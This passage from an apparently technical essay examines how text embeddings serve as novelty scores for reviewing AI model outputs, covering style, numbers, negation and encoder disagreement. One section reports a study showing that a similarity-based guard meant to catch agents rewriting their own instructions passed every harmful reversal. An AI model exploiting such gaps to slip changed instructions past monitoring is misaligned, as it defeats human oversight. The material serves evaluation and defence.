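This has the form of a squared Mahalanobis distance, but the spread comes from the training pairs instead of the reference set. The more often matching texts differ along a direction, the less weight that direction gets.

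Of the earlier outputs, A, the known error in new words, is at (3, 0.2), and B, the new error in known words, is at (0.3, 2). If the training pairs are paraphrases, with a variance of 4 in wording and 0.04 in content, then without the constant A has a squared distance of 3.25 and B about 100. If the pairs are instead texts by one author on different subjects, and the two variances swap, A has about 225 and B has 3.25.

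Many training pairs are in between. A title and its article, or a question and its answer, are worded differently but often share a source and its register, so style varies little within pairs and keeps much of its weight in the embedding.

Real encoders fall short of the ideal one that the formula describes. The ideal encoder would give doses a large weight because matching texts rarely disagree about them. But the actual loss is almost flat once the negatives are far away, as the value of 0.009 showed, so training does little to teach a real encoder to distinguish doses.

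Researchers who want vectors for style use the same kind of loss with different pairs. *Challenging Assumptions in Learning Generic Text Style Embeddings* (2025) treats sentences in the same style as matches and sentences in other styles as negatives. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested two models, CISR and LUAR, that learned from matching texts by the same author. Only CISR's training required the matching texts to be on different topics. When topic could help decide whether two passages had the same author, one version of LUAR scored 86.8 out of 100 and CISR scored 79.4. When topic could not help, CISR did better, with 65.6 against 61.1. The two models differ in other ways too, but we would expect these results if LUAR had kept topic as a clue to authorship.

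### How much style remains

Rivera Soto and colleagues built STEB, the Style Text Embedding Benchmark, to measure how well vectors capture style. It has 96 datasets, with tasks such as matching texts by author and grouping them by register. One task, probing, trains a simple classifier to predict a linguistic feature from a text's vector. The classifier sorts texts into five equally common levels of the feature, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

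For comparison, the researchers included vectors made by counting. One kind counts function words such as "the" and "you", and another counts short sequences of characters, words and parts of speech, giving more weight to rarer sequences.

| Source of the vectors | Overall score | Probing accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, sentence encoder | 34.7 | 43.0 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, sentence encoder | 40.3 | 45.6 |
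| E5-large-v2, sentence encoder | 41.8 | 49.0 |
| Function-word counts | 36.5 | 38.0 |
| Weighted sequence counts | 41.5 | 55.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, pretrained only | 47.1 | 57.9 |
| LUAR-CRUD, trained for authorship | 50.8 | 53.8 |

The sentence encoders carry about as much information about style as simple counts do, and less than pretrained models that had no contrastive training. This suggests that training for meaning removes some style information, although the table does not compare any one model before and after such training. The researchers conclude that semantic encoders consistently fail at stylistic tasks. That is fair for identifying authors, but much less style information than that task needs can distort a novelty score.

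Probing shows which features a trained classifier can extract from embeddings, which may differ from the features that affect the distance between them. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, a 2026 study of authorship models, found that probes could recover word length, capitalisation, punctuation and function-word frequency equally well from three fine-tuned models, and similarly well from the general encoder E5. Yet performance on authorship differed fourfold between models, so the same features can be present in two embedding spaces but affect distance by very different amounts.

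STEB also has tasks that use cosine similarity directly. One uses it to detect whether the texts in a pair share a label such as author, with pairs drawn from fixed lists. The AUROC was 0.647 for E5 and 0.639 for all-mpnet, but only 0.528 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Style therefore has a modest effect on distance in the first two spaces and probably a small one in the third. Topic may account for part of these figures, because only some of the pairs control for it.

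Style can affect a vector's direction as well as its length, so cosine similarity, which ignores length, may not isolate semantic alignment as *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes. *ConSCompF* (2025), which presents a method for comparing language models by their outputs, used a small encoder trained on sentence meaning and concluded that it could distinguish the models' writing styles. Models also differ in what they assert, so this result does not isolate style, but a novelty score has to handle the same kind of text. Tests with reworded and altered texts are needed to determine whether style outweighs meaning when the two conflict.

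### Topic is easier than the specific claim

Encoders capture broad topic fairly well and narrower questions less well. Yoo (2026), in *Topic Is Not Agenda*, used citations to divide 3.58 million scientific papers into sub-fields and each sub-field into research agendas. For example, ultraviolet and near-infrared studies of one type of young star belong to the same sub-field but different agendas. Yoo then embedded the titles and abstracts of 1.6 million of these papers with four encoders and looked up each paper's ten nearest neighbours within its scientific domain.

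Depending on the encoder, 45% to 52% of the neighbours came from the same sub-field, but only 15% to 21% shared the research agenda. By chance, fewer than 3% would share a sub-field and fewer than 0.05% an agenda. Replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder with the 8-billion version raised the agenda figure by only 3 to 5 percentage points.

The second result is less bad than it looks, because even a perfect encoder would have scored well below 100%. Agendas averaged 19 papers, excluding single-paper groups, and the search covered fewer than half of all papers, so many papers had fewer than ten others from their own agenda to find. Still, a new answer on a familiar subject can have many close neighbours that address a different question, and a nearest-neighbour score would then rate it as familiar.

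Numbers are harder for encoders. Opitz and Michail tested 24 encoders on short phrases such as "5 metres", where the correct order of distances is clear. For example, "2 metres" should be closer to "2.5 metres" than to "7 metres". The encoders ranked 68% of these comparisons correctly on average, against 50% for guessing, and the best reached 75%. Both all-mpnet and the smallest Qwen3 encoder placed "2.5 metres" closer to "7.5 metres" than to "3 metres".

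To find out why, they drew 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000. They then compared each encoder's similarities with how close the numbers were in value and in written form, measured by the number of character or token edits needed to turn one string into the other. For 19 of the 24 encoders, similarity followed written form more than value.

The gap between the associations with character-level form and with numerical value varied greatly across encoders. Kendall's tau for Google's EmbeddingGemma was 0.52 for characters and 0.03 for value, while for all-mpnet it was 0.28 and 0.26. Among pairs of whole numbers, which are the closest match to most doses, the association was stronger for character-level form than for value in all 24 encoders.

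In written form, 5 is one edit away from both 50 and 6. An encoder that mostly follows written form would treat a tenfold overdose much like a slight one. It could also place 999 far from 1,001, because they share no digits. These tests used bare numbers and short phrases. A full sentence gives an encoder more context, but context shared by both answers does little to separate them.

Reweighting the vector's coordinates didn't solve the problem. Opitz and Michail trained a linear model to predict the true difference between two measurements from the coordinate-by-coordinate differences of their vectors. On held-out pairs, the average tau rose only from 0.33 to 0.36, and no encoder exceeded 0.52. A diagonal Mahalanobis distance also reweights coordinates, but without using labels, so it is unlikely to do better. Opitz and Michail suspect that contrastive training does too little to make encoders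 organise the space by quantity, which fits the earlier example of the missing 50 mg negative.

Encoders also have a length limit, so a number late in a text can have no effect on the vector. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, embedded the titles and abstracts of 500,000 papers. The encoder MiniLM, at its standard limit of 256 tokens, cut off the end of almost half of them. If a long answer were cut off in the same way, a wrong dose in its last paragraph would not affect its novelty score.

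### The same text in a different space

Changing the encoder changes how novel the same text looks. Nakajima and colleagues studied a creativity test that asks for ten nouns as different from each other as possible. The score is 100 times the average cosine distance between the first seven valid words. It measures the distance between words in a list rather than their distance to a reference set, but it depends on the vectors in the same way.

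The standard version of the test uses GloVe, which builds each word's vector from how often the word occurs near other words. GloVe vectors partly reflect how common a word is, which can inflate the scores of lists with rare nouns, such as a pharmacist's list of uncommon drugs. A comparison of GloVe with Sentence-BERT (SBERT), a sentence encoder built on BERT, measured rarity by surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's frequency in a large body of text. Each extra unit of surprisal raised the GloVe score by 1.3 to 1.7 points more than the SBERT score, on a scale where most results fall between 60 and 110.

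The two sources ranked 15 language models in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73. In a second task, where the nouns also had to relate to a given word, the rankings from GloVe, SBERT and fastText, a word-vector method similar to GloVe, correlated at 0.87 to 0.96. Rankings from BERT without sentence training had little or no correlation with the others (−0.07 to 0.28). All these rankings use averages over hundreds of lists, but a reviewer has to rank single texts.

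Two encoders can disagree about a single text because similarity has no fixed definition. *Situating Sentence Embedders with Nearest Neighbor Overlap* (2019) illustrates this with the sentence "Mary gave the book to John". A method that only counts words treats "John gave the book to Mary" as identical, while another may find "Mary gave the dictionary to John" more similar. The paper proposed comparing encoders by how many nearest neighbours they share.

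Three later studies did this. Treny Ortega compared ten models, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 encoders, and Chen and colleagues compared several pairs. The last two report the Jaccard index, which is the number of texts in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of equal length with an index of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their entries.

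| Comparison | Texts searched | List length | Approximate share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, contrastive encoders | 5,000 | 1 | 70–80% |
| Chen and colleagues, contrastive encoders | 5,000 | 50 | 54–62% |
| Caspari and colleagues, Mistral-based and OpenAI encoders | 171,000 | 10 | 31% |
| Treny Ortega, average over ten models | Papers from one field and period | 25 | 30% |
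| Treny Ortega, average over ten models | 400,000 | 25 | 17.5% |

The overlap tends to shrink as the collection grows, probably because more texts are candidates for each place. Treny Ortega's averages may understate the agreement among typical encoders, since four of the ten models had no training on sentence similarity. But Caspari and colleagues tested only purpose-built encoders, and most pairs still had a top-ten Jaccard index below 0.5, meaning they shared fewer than seven of their ten neighbours.

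A different neighbour does not necessarily mean a different novelty score, because the score uses only the distance to the neighbour. When Chen and colleagues compared distances directly, they found that distances in the two spaces correlated well for pairs of texts that were close together, at above 0.8 on one dataset, but had near-zero correlation for pairs far apart. They computed each correlation within a narrow band of distances, which lowers it, so the result doesn't mean that encoders fail to distinguish near pairs from far ones. It suggests that a near-copy of a reviewed answer will look familiar in most spaces, while the order of the most distant answers, which a reviewer reads first, depends heavily on the encoder.

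Treny Ortega's results seem to show the opposite, with the models agreeing more on the broad arrangement than on the detail. Their agreement was 0.94 for the average positions of 26 research fields and about 0.63 for individual papers within a field, where 1 means the same pattern of relationships. The two findings are compatible because averaging over 256 papers per field removes most of the differences between individual papers, and a paper's 25 nearest neighbours are often much less similar to it than a near-copy would be.

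The choice of encoder also affects which subjects look novel. Treny Ortega used the angles between papers' vectors to measure how spread out each field was, then compared every pair of fields. In 80.6% of the pairs, at least two models consistently ranked the two fields in opposite orders. Many of these reversals were small, and the share fell to 29.5% when only differences above 5% counted. Subtracting the average vector of the 52,000 papers compared, which moves the point from which angles are measured, reduced the original 80.6% to 46.5%. Nearest-neighbour distances are generally larger where texts are more spread out, so the pharmacist's list could fill with answers about antibiotics under one encoder and answers about heart drugs under another.

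She could check for this by ranking the answers with a second encoder. If the two encoders produce similar spaces, though, their agreement is weak evidence that the ranking would hold in another space. *Map of Encoders* (2026) found that the encoders most similar to a given encoder are versions fine-tuned from the same parent model. Caspari and colleagues found that even three encoders from different developers, bge-large, UAE and mxbai, produced almost the same space.

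## When wording and meaning point in opposite directions

Two encoders can produce the same ranking and both be wrong if they are more sensitive to an answer's wording than to its meaning. Ordinary texts rarely reveal this problem because answers that differ in content usually differ in wording too. A useful test compares a paraphrase that keeps the facts with a near-copy that changes one fact, as with the pharmacist's outputs A and B.

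### A long rewrite against a near-copy

Adeola (2026) built FOF-Bench, a set of 83,263 such tests, in *Focus On Facts*. Each test starts from a passage, typically 50 to 500 words long, taken from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, short stories or a set of reasoning problems. A language model from Mistral wrote two versions of it. For one, the model was told to rewrite the passage in a different style, keeping every fact and adding none, and the result was usually much longer. The other kept almost all the wording but changed one thing, such as a name, a number, the direction of an effect or the order of two events.

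One passage, for example, reports calculations of the energy that charged particles lose outside a magnesium surface. The near-copy replaces magnesium with beryllium. The rewrite keeps magnesium but opens with "In this highly detailed scientific work" and uses more than twice as many words.

Adeola ran 8,327 of these triplets through F2LLM-v2-80M, a small sentence encoder. In 99.58% of them, the near-copy with the wrong fact was closer to the original than the rewrite was. The near-copy's average cosine similarity to the original was 0.9919, against 0.8269 for the rewrite. The corresponding cosine distances are 0.008 and 0.173, so if the original were the only reviewed answer, the harmless rewrite would on average get about 21 times the novelty score of the new error.

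### How much of the effect is length

The rewrites averaged 574 words, while the originals and near-copies averaged 116. The encoder could therefore have been responding to length or padding more than to the changed wording.

Adeola checked this by comparing rewrites that had grown by different amounts. In the quarter that grew least, to under 3.56 times the original length, the rewrite's similarity was on average 0.119 below the near-copy's. In the quarter that grew most, to at least 6.70 times, it was 0.217 below. So length, or something that comes with it, explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it, since the gap is still wide in the quarter that grew least. However, many rewrites in that quarter may still be two or three times as long as their originals, and the test never compares texts of equal length.

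Long rewrites also tend to add content. In one short story, a woman receives birthday greetings in French and German. The rewrite adds that she was pleasantly surprised and that most of the greetings were in those two languages. Adeola did not have people check how often this happened, so some of the distance that looks like a penalty for rewording may come from added claims.

Results are much less extreme with short paraphrases. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took pairs of sentences that people had rated as nearly equivalent and made a negated copy of the first sentence in each pair. On average, eight general-purpose encoders placed the first sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negated copy 77.25% of the time. In one of the errors, bge-base gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.88 to its paraphrase and 0.96 to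 its negated copy. When people had rated the two original sentences as only roughly equivalent, the encoders placed the first sentence closer to its negated copy about half of the time.

The two studies used different encoders and different kinds of change, so length may not be the only reason their results differ. Still, the gap between 77% and 0.42% correct suggests that Adeola's figure depends heavily on how much the rewrites differed from the originals.

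Which distances a test compares also matters. In *MOLDCAST*, Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) took pairs of nearly identical sentences from real Wikipedia edits that changed one fact, such as a town's population. They reworded each sentence by machine-translating it into German and back, then measured which of the two original sentences the reworded one was closer to. A standard encoder placed the reworded sentence closer to the one with the wrong fact for only 1.2% of 3,932 test sentences, nearly the reverse of the FOF-Bench result.

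The two results are compatible. In the Wikipedia test, both candidates differ in wording from the reworded sentence by about the same amount, so the changed fact determines which is closer. The correct candidate also shares slightly more words with that sentence, because Banerjee and Usbeck kept only paraphrases that preserved every number and capitalised word. The test shows that a changed fact has some effect on distance, but that effect could come from matching strings. A novelty ranking is more like FOF-Bench, because it compares outputs with different amounts of rewording against a fixed reviewed answer to decide which ones the reviewer should read.

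### Training on altered copies

FOF-Bench provides near-copies with a wrong fact, a kind of negative example that ordinary contrastive training usually lacks. Adeola fine-tuned the same encoder on 66,610 of the triplets with the usual contrastive loss and called the result FOF-80M.

| Result on the 8,327 test triplets | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, rewrite with the same facts | 0.8269 | 0.9823 |
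| Average similarity, near-copy with one changed fact | 0.9919 | 0.9495 |
| Triplets with the rewrite closer | 0.42% | 29.37% |
| AUROC, rewrites against near-copies | 0.007 | 0.400 |

The averages are now in the right order, but about 70% of individual triplets are not. This can happen if a minority of altered copies moved a long way. For example, if the rewrite led by 0.13 in three triplets out of ten and trailed by 0.01 in the other seven, the average lead would be 0.032, close to the 0.033 that Adeola measured. The AUROC is more relevant for ranking because it compares texts from different triplets. It is 0.400, which means a random altered copy still has only a 40% chance of looking more novel than a random rewrite.

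The fine-tuned encoder no longer penalised long rewrites more than short ones. The correlation between a rewrite's expansion and its lead over the near-copy went from −0.425 to −0.021. The encoder ordered 30.2% of triplets correctly when the rewrite fitted within its 1,024-token limit, compared with 22.9% when it had cut off the end of the rewrite. This is decent evidence that FOF-80M does not simply favour longer texts.

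This is weaker evidence that the encoder learned to compare facts, because the rewrites share one language model's padded style and the near-copies do not. Adeola acknowledges that training could have relied on such cues. Banerjee and Usbeck found a similar problem in two existing benchmarks for finding contradictions, where GPT-4 had written both the contradictions and the paraphrases. A single feature of their trained model separated the two kinds with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.99 from the passage alone, without the statement it was supposed to contradict.

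Fine-tuning also made the encoder worse at other tasks. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, the gap in average similarity between entailing and contradictory pairs shrank from 0.224 to 0.085. A classifier trained on the embeddings to tell them apart fell from 87% to 70% accuracy. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with expert ratings, the correlation between a summary's similarity to its article and its rated factual consistency dropped from 0.206 to 0.020.

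Adeola attributes much of this to a penalty for omission, since every rewrite in training kept all the facts. One football summary that the experts rated fully consistent fell from a similarity of 0.910 to 0.449, apparently because it left out details from the article. Another summary, which combined the article's real names with false claims, rose from 0.410 to 0.895. In the pharmacist's list, an encoder like this could push a correct but shortened version of a reviewed answer to the top, while an answer that mixes up which of two familiar drugs raises the other's level stays near the bottom.

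### A guard that let every change through

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, studied software that already relies on these distances. Agent systems, in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, often rewrite their own instructions along the way. Some have a check that embeds the old and new versions and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below a fixed value. Other components use the same comparison to drop duplicate documents or decide whether a stored answer fits a new question.

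Frias audited a guard in production use that raised an alarm when similarity fell below 0.60. He gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning of an instruction, and it flagged none of them. In one, an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness became an instruction to administer it, and the similarity was still 0.9608.

The guard failed partly because its similarity threshold of 0.60 was too low, but a better threshold would not have helped much. The guard passed all 56 harmful rewrites, which scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and all 15 harmless rewrites, which scored between 0.869 and 0.993. These ranges overlap almost entirely. Even when Frias chose the threshold on the test texts themselves, the guard's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless rewrites) never exceeded 0.58.

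Frias traces this to how people edit. A writer usually reverses an instruction by changing a word or two, but restates it faithfully in fresh language by replacing most of the words. He measured word overlap with the original using the Jaccard index, and found about 0.72 for typical reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. A score based on wording will therefore rate the reversal as more faithful than the restatement.

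The same pattern can distort an evaluation. Frias compared close-worded reversals with distant-worded restatements, treating the reversals as the OOD texts. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, and at most 0.04 in the rest. Because the comparison changes wording and meaning together, it can't show which of them the encoders responded to, so these scores don't show that the encoders get meaning backwards.

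### Holding the wording fixed

To separate wording from meaning, Frias wrote four variants of each instruction, one for each combination of close or distant wording and the same or opposite meaning. The table gives an example for "Never take these tablets with alcohol." The sentences and similarities are invented.

| Variant | Meaning | Word overlap | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't take these tablets with alcohol. | Same | 0.71 | 0.97 |
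| Always take these tablets with alcohol. | Opposite | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Avoid drinking while on this medicine. | Same | 0 | 0.70 |
| Drinking is fine while on this medicine. | Opposite | 0 | 0.62 |

Comparing "Always take" with "Avoid drinking" reproduces the misleading test. The dangerous sentence has the higher similarity, so the AUROC is 0. The fair comparisons pair sentences with equal overlap, "Always" with "Don't" and "Drinking is fine" with "Avoid drinking". In both pairs, the sentence with the opposite meaning has the lower similarity, so the AUROC is 1. The similarity scores in this example reflect meaning, but wording affects them more.

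Real encoders fall between these extremes. Frias tested nine configurations of seven encoders on 80 pairs, split between two tasks. All nine separated close wording from distant wording almost perfectly, with AUROCs from 0.975 to 1. At matched overlap, their AUROCs for meaning ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The production guard's configuration was at chance, with 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other.

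The strongest encoders did considerably better on the most relevant contrast, a full reversal against a paraphrase when both keep most of the original words. On the two tasks, bge reached 0.900 and 0.790, and mxbai reached 0.895 and 0.820. It is therefore too simple to conclude that embeddings contain no information about reversals. Frias nearly made a similar error when he briefly treated the result of an unmatched comparison as a main finding. In that comparison, reversals moved the embedding less than restatements did in all 180 cases. When word overlap was held constant, reversals moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

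These figures are rough because each combination of wording and meaning had only ten pairs per task, a single annotator labelled the pairs, and one language model generated the sentences. The 95% confidence interval for bge's 0.900 runs from 0.73 to 1.

Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, found lower scores in a larger test using PAWS-X, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words, like the earlier pair about Mary, John and the book. Deng sampled the pairs so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had the same word overlap, then tested 19 encoders on 900 English pairs. Most had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best reached 0.70. One likely reason the scores were lower is that Frias's reversals usually replace or insert a word, while many PAWS-X pairs keep the same words in a different order, which could change a single vector less.

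### One threshold for two kinds of wording

In the invented example, no single threshold works for both pairs of sentences. A threshold of 0.95 works for the similarly worded pair but flags the harmless "Avoid drinking". A threshold of 0.66 works for the differently worded pair but misses the dangerous "Always take".

Frias found the same problem in real encoders. The best thresholds for close and distant wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. He also tested every configuration at five thresholds taken from existing software. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

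Ranking the answers instead of setting a threshold does not solve the problem. Sorted by distance, the four sentences are "Drinking is fine", "Avoid drinking", "Always take" and "Don't take". If the pharmacist has time to read only two, she reads one dangerous sentence and one harmless one, and misses the advice to always take the tablets with alcohol. The AUROC is 0.75 over all four sentences, even though it is 1 within each kind of wording.

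An obvious remedy is to correct for the overlap, which is easy to measure. Frias fitted a classifier that used both cosine similarity and word overlap, and he predicted in advance that it would work. It scored 0.750 on his earlier set of rewrites but only 0.533 on texts from a separate writing session, where 0.5 is chance. Faithful rewrites in the earlier set had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50, while those in the new set ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. A correction that fitted one writer's habits therefore failed on another's. (The second "writer" was a language model working without access to the first set, so the difference between two people could be larger.)

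Two other repairs also failed. Keeping the guard but replacing its encoder with mxbai, one of the two strongest in the matched test, gave 0.485 on the earlier set and 0.433 on the new one. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, reading both together, had an AUROC of 0.831 on the earlier set and 0.533 on the new one. The new set had only 30 harmful and 10 harmless rewrites, and the confidence interval for the 0.533 runs from 0.36 to 0.71. The evidence is too weak to rule these repairs out, but it shows that a team testing a repair on its own texts could get a misleadingly good result.

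For novelty scoring, this matters most when the policy changes. Suppose someone tunes a correction for wording on outputs from one assistant. A new version may paraphrase more freely, and nothing in Frias's results suggests the old correction would still work.

### Negation, doses and obligations

In Frias's audit, the guard's encoder was worst at detecting a change from "must" to "should", with AUROCs of 0.000 and 0.125 on the two sets of rewrites. Changed quantities or units were next, at 0.160 and 0.067. Negation, which people usually cite as the weak point of embeddings, was close to chance, at 0.433 and 0.442. These tests did not match the overlap, so the values below 0.5 partly reflect the reworded harmless texts. The order of the three is still informative because they were all compared with the same harmless texts.

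In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger embedding models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters. A model succeeded if it placed a text and its paraphrase closer to each other than either was to a similarly worded text with a different meaning. The models were nearly perfect on short factual statements where the altered version named a different entity. They did poorly on descriptions where only an attribute changed, such as a colour or size, or only a relation, such as who does what to whom. A wrong dose changes an attribute, and confusing which drug affects the other changes a relation, so both errors are probably among the difficult cases.

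Sentence encoders can still handle negation badly in individual cases. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with SONAR, a sentence encoder from Meta. The original is a long sentence saying that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. Adding one word moved the vector less than adding two, even though the one word reversed the meaning. This is a single example, but many sentences in medical answers are about as long, and a longer sentence leaves more unchanged text around the "not".

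Cao's experiments suggest that some of the missing information is in the vector with too little weight. Cosine similarity is a sum of one term per coordinate. For each coordinate $k$, Cao took the term from the similarity between a text and its paraphrase, subtracted the term from the similarity between the text and its negated version, and averaged this difference over many examples. With $\bar v_k$ for the average after rescaling, the coordinate gets the weight

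$$w_k = \frac{e^{a \bar v_k}}{\sum_j e^{a \bar v_j}},$$

where $a$ controls how uneven the weights are. On a harder test that mixes negations with antonyms, 200 training examples raised the average accuracy of the eight general-purpose encoders from 59% to 74%, where guessing would give 33%.

A diagonal Mahalanobis distance has no such examples to learn from, so there is no particular reason to expect it to produce the same weights. Reweighting barely helped with quantities, and it also did little on PAWS-X, where Deng trained a linear classifier on one encoder's vectors and raised its AUROC only from 0.588 to 0.607.

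Another approach is to train the encoder itself on negated text. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), Truong, Verspoor and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder all-mpnet on about 248,000 triplets written with GPT-3.5. Each triplet contained a sentence, a hedged version as the positive ("I will probably go to school") and a negated version as the negative ("I will not go to school").

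The resulting encoder, HedgeMPNet, is more sensitive to negation. The similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85. On NevIR, a search test with pairs of contrasting questions, the original encoder ranked the documents correctly for both questions in 8.1% of pairs and HedgeMPNet in 40.6%, compared with 25% by chance. The original encoder did worse than chance probably because it tended to rank the same document first for both questions.

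The gain again came with lower average scores on other tasks, which fell from 43.1 to 35.8 on general search and from 43.7 to 36.9 on grouping texts by topic. Deng saw a similar trade-off when fine-tuning three encoders on PAWS-X. Their AUROCs rose to 0.87–0.93 on PAWS-X but fell from 0.81–0.83 to 0.69–0.74 on recognising duplicate questions on a website. In both cases, training made the encoders better at detecting one kind of difference but not at comparing meaning in general.

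HedgeMPNet's training may even make some errors harder to find. Frias suggests this line of work as a possible remedy for weakened obligations, but the training treats a hedged sentence as a match for the unhedged one, which pulls their embeddings together. If a reviewed answer says that a patient must stop taking a drug and a new one says that the patient should probably stop, HedgeMPNet could well rate the new answer as more familiar than the original encoder would.

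### From pairs to a reference set

Adeola and Frias each compared pairs of texts and did not rank outputs against a reference set. Applying their results to novelty scores therefore requires an inference, which is stronger for near-copies than for rewrites.

Suppose the score is the distance to the single nearest reference text. Then for any reviewed answer $r_0$,

$$N(x) = \min_{r \in R} d(x, r) \le d(x, r_0).$$

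If an output with a new error is 0.008 from a reviewed answer, its novelty score is at most 0.008, whatever else the reference set contains. A faithful rewrite at 0.173 might appropriately score lower than 0.173, because another reviewed answer might be closer. Adeola tested the original encoder on a separate collection of texts in several styles, and in 99.87% of comparisons it placed the same content in a different style closer than different content. A reworded familiar error would therefore usually still rank below an answer on an unrelated subject. The near-copy with a new error is probably the more serious problem for the pharmacist, because it stays at the bottom of the list.

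(The bound does not hold for a Mahalanobis distance, which could still give the near-copy a high score if the changed fact moved the vector along a low-variance direction.)

A few experiments come closer to novelty scoring. In one, Frias tested a filter in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. The filter drops a document as redundant if its similarity to another exceeds 0.95, which amounts to a novelty score with a threshold. On Frias's texts, it discarded the disagreeing document 20% to 90% of the time.

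Kersting and colleagues scored novelty against two large collections. In one experiment, a language model rewrote sentences from US federal regulations, either keeping or changing their meaning, and the researchers measured how far each rewritten passage was from its nearest neighbour in the original text. Cosine distance separated the two kinds of rewrite with an AUROC of 0.919. However, wording and meaning mostly changed together. The instructions for the faithful rewrites asked for only a slight change of wording, while many of the other rewrites reversed a sentence's meaning or radically distorted it. A score that follows wording can therefore do very well on this test, which makes the result weaker evidence against the earlier findings than the high AUROC suggests.

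Their second experiment was less favourable. They compared ten books missing from a large store of English literature with translations of ten books that were in it. On average, the translations were closer to the store, with a cosine distance of 0.46 against 0.55 for the missing books. But a French *Pride and Prejudice* scored as more novel (0.557) than *The Burning of Chelsea* (0.495), although the store contained Austen's novel and lacked the other book. Translation is a hard test of rewording, but SONAR should do well on it because its training is supposed to make vectors independent of language.

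Deng's simulated help desk is perhaps the closest match to output B. It had a store of 2,222 sentences. Some incoming queries were new sentences, and the only similar sentence in the store used nearly the same words with a different meaning. The system should have treated these queries as unknown, but it accepted 99% of them as known, using cosine similarity and a threshold chosen on other queries.

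Reading both texts together helped considerably. Deng gave a language model the two sentences in a single input and trained a simple classifier on one of its hidden states. On the PAWS-X pairs, this reached AUROCs of roughly 0.90 to 0.96 with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The same kind of classifier was near chance when the model processed the sentences separately. In the help desk, the encoder still found the candidates, but checking them with the joint method cut the share of new sentences accepted as known from 99% to 45%.

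A reviewer could do something similar by finding the nearest reviewed answer to each output and having a model compare the two, though the choice of model matters. Deng tested six models that score two texts together. The three from the BGE family had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.94, while the other three, built to judge whether a passage is relevant to a search, had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.64.

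## Style and content in the novelty of whole responses

Most of the tests so far changed one fact or one instruction and measured how far the vector moved. A whole response can differ from familiar ones in subject, structure and tone at once, and a novelty score combines these differences into one number. To see which differences affect the score, researchers need long texts that differ in only one respect.

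### Stories with one feature changed

Namuduri, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) created such texts for *GENIE*, a study of novelty in stories. They took 100 stories by language models and had another model edit each one, changing one feature at a time, with three versions per feature. The six features were characters, point of view, plot, setting, relationships between characters, and style. One setting edit, for example, replaced a grocery store with a market on river barges. The researchers also had a model write three paraphrases of each story, meant to keep all of its content.

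They then scored every version by its average cosine distance from stories by other models. They measured the effect of each change with Cohen's *d*, here the average shift in the score divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. It was 0.81 for a new setting, 0.68 for a new style, 0.45 for a paraphrase and 0.22 for a new plot. Despite the 0.45, they class cosine distance as robust to paraphrase because it passed a test of statistical equivalence.

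### How a paraphrase effect of 0.45 can pass as no effect

The two results are compatible because they scale the average shift differently. Cohen's *d* divides it by how much the shifts vary from story to story. The equivalence test checks whether it is smaller than 0.2 standard deviations of the original stories' scores. A tiny shift that is similar for every story can therefore have a large *d* and still pass the equivalence test.

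The average shift, estimated from the effect sizes and the rounded published averages, was about 0.006 for a paraphrase, 0.011 for a new plot and 0.03 for a new setting. A paraphrase moved the score about half as far as a new plot, even though its effect size was twice as large. The shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.01 for paraphrases and 0.05 for new plots.

For a ranking, the effect size measures how consistently a change moves texts in one direction. If the shifts follow a bell curve, about 67% of paraphrases scored higher than their originals, compared with 59% of stories with new plots. On the same assumption, if one copy of a story were paraphrased and another given a new plot, the copy with the new plot would rank higher only about 54% of the time. A copy with a new setting would rank above the paraphrase about 73% of the time.

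The equivalence test limits how far the average paraphrase can rise in the ranking. If scores are normally distributed, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would move a text from the middle of the ranking to about the 58th percentile. The effect is relatively larger at the top. The pharmacist reads 50 of 5,000 answers, and the same shift would raise a reworded answer's chance of being among them from 1% to about 1.7%. So paraphrasing alone would not fill her list with familiar answers, but the list might still omit the answers with new content.

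An edit to the plot can make a story more ordinary, so not every new plot should raise a novelty score. GENIE's own plot score, described below, fell after 23% of the plot edits. The small response of cosine distance is still surprising, because the plot edits were large. The researchers judged that only 22% of them left the rest of the story largely intact, compared with 87% of the setting edits.

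Style edits changed cosine distance by 0.05 on average, more than edits to any other feature and roughly five times as much as plot edits. They went beyond rewording; one proposed turning a story into a folktale full of omens and repetition. The researchers had already removed more than half of the style edits because the results were no longer prose, so the average excludes stories rewritten as logs or reports. With this embedding model, then, changing the voice of a story has a large effect on the score, but careful paraphrasing does not.

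### Paraphrase and the other measures

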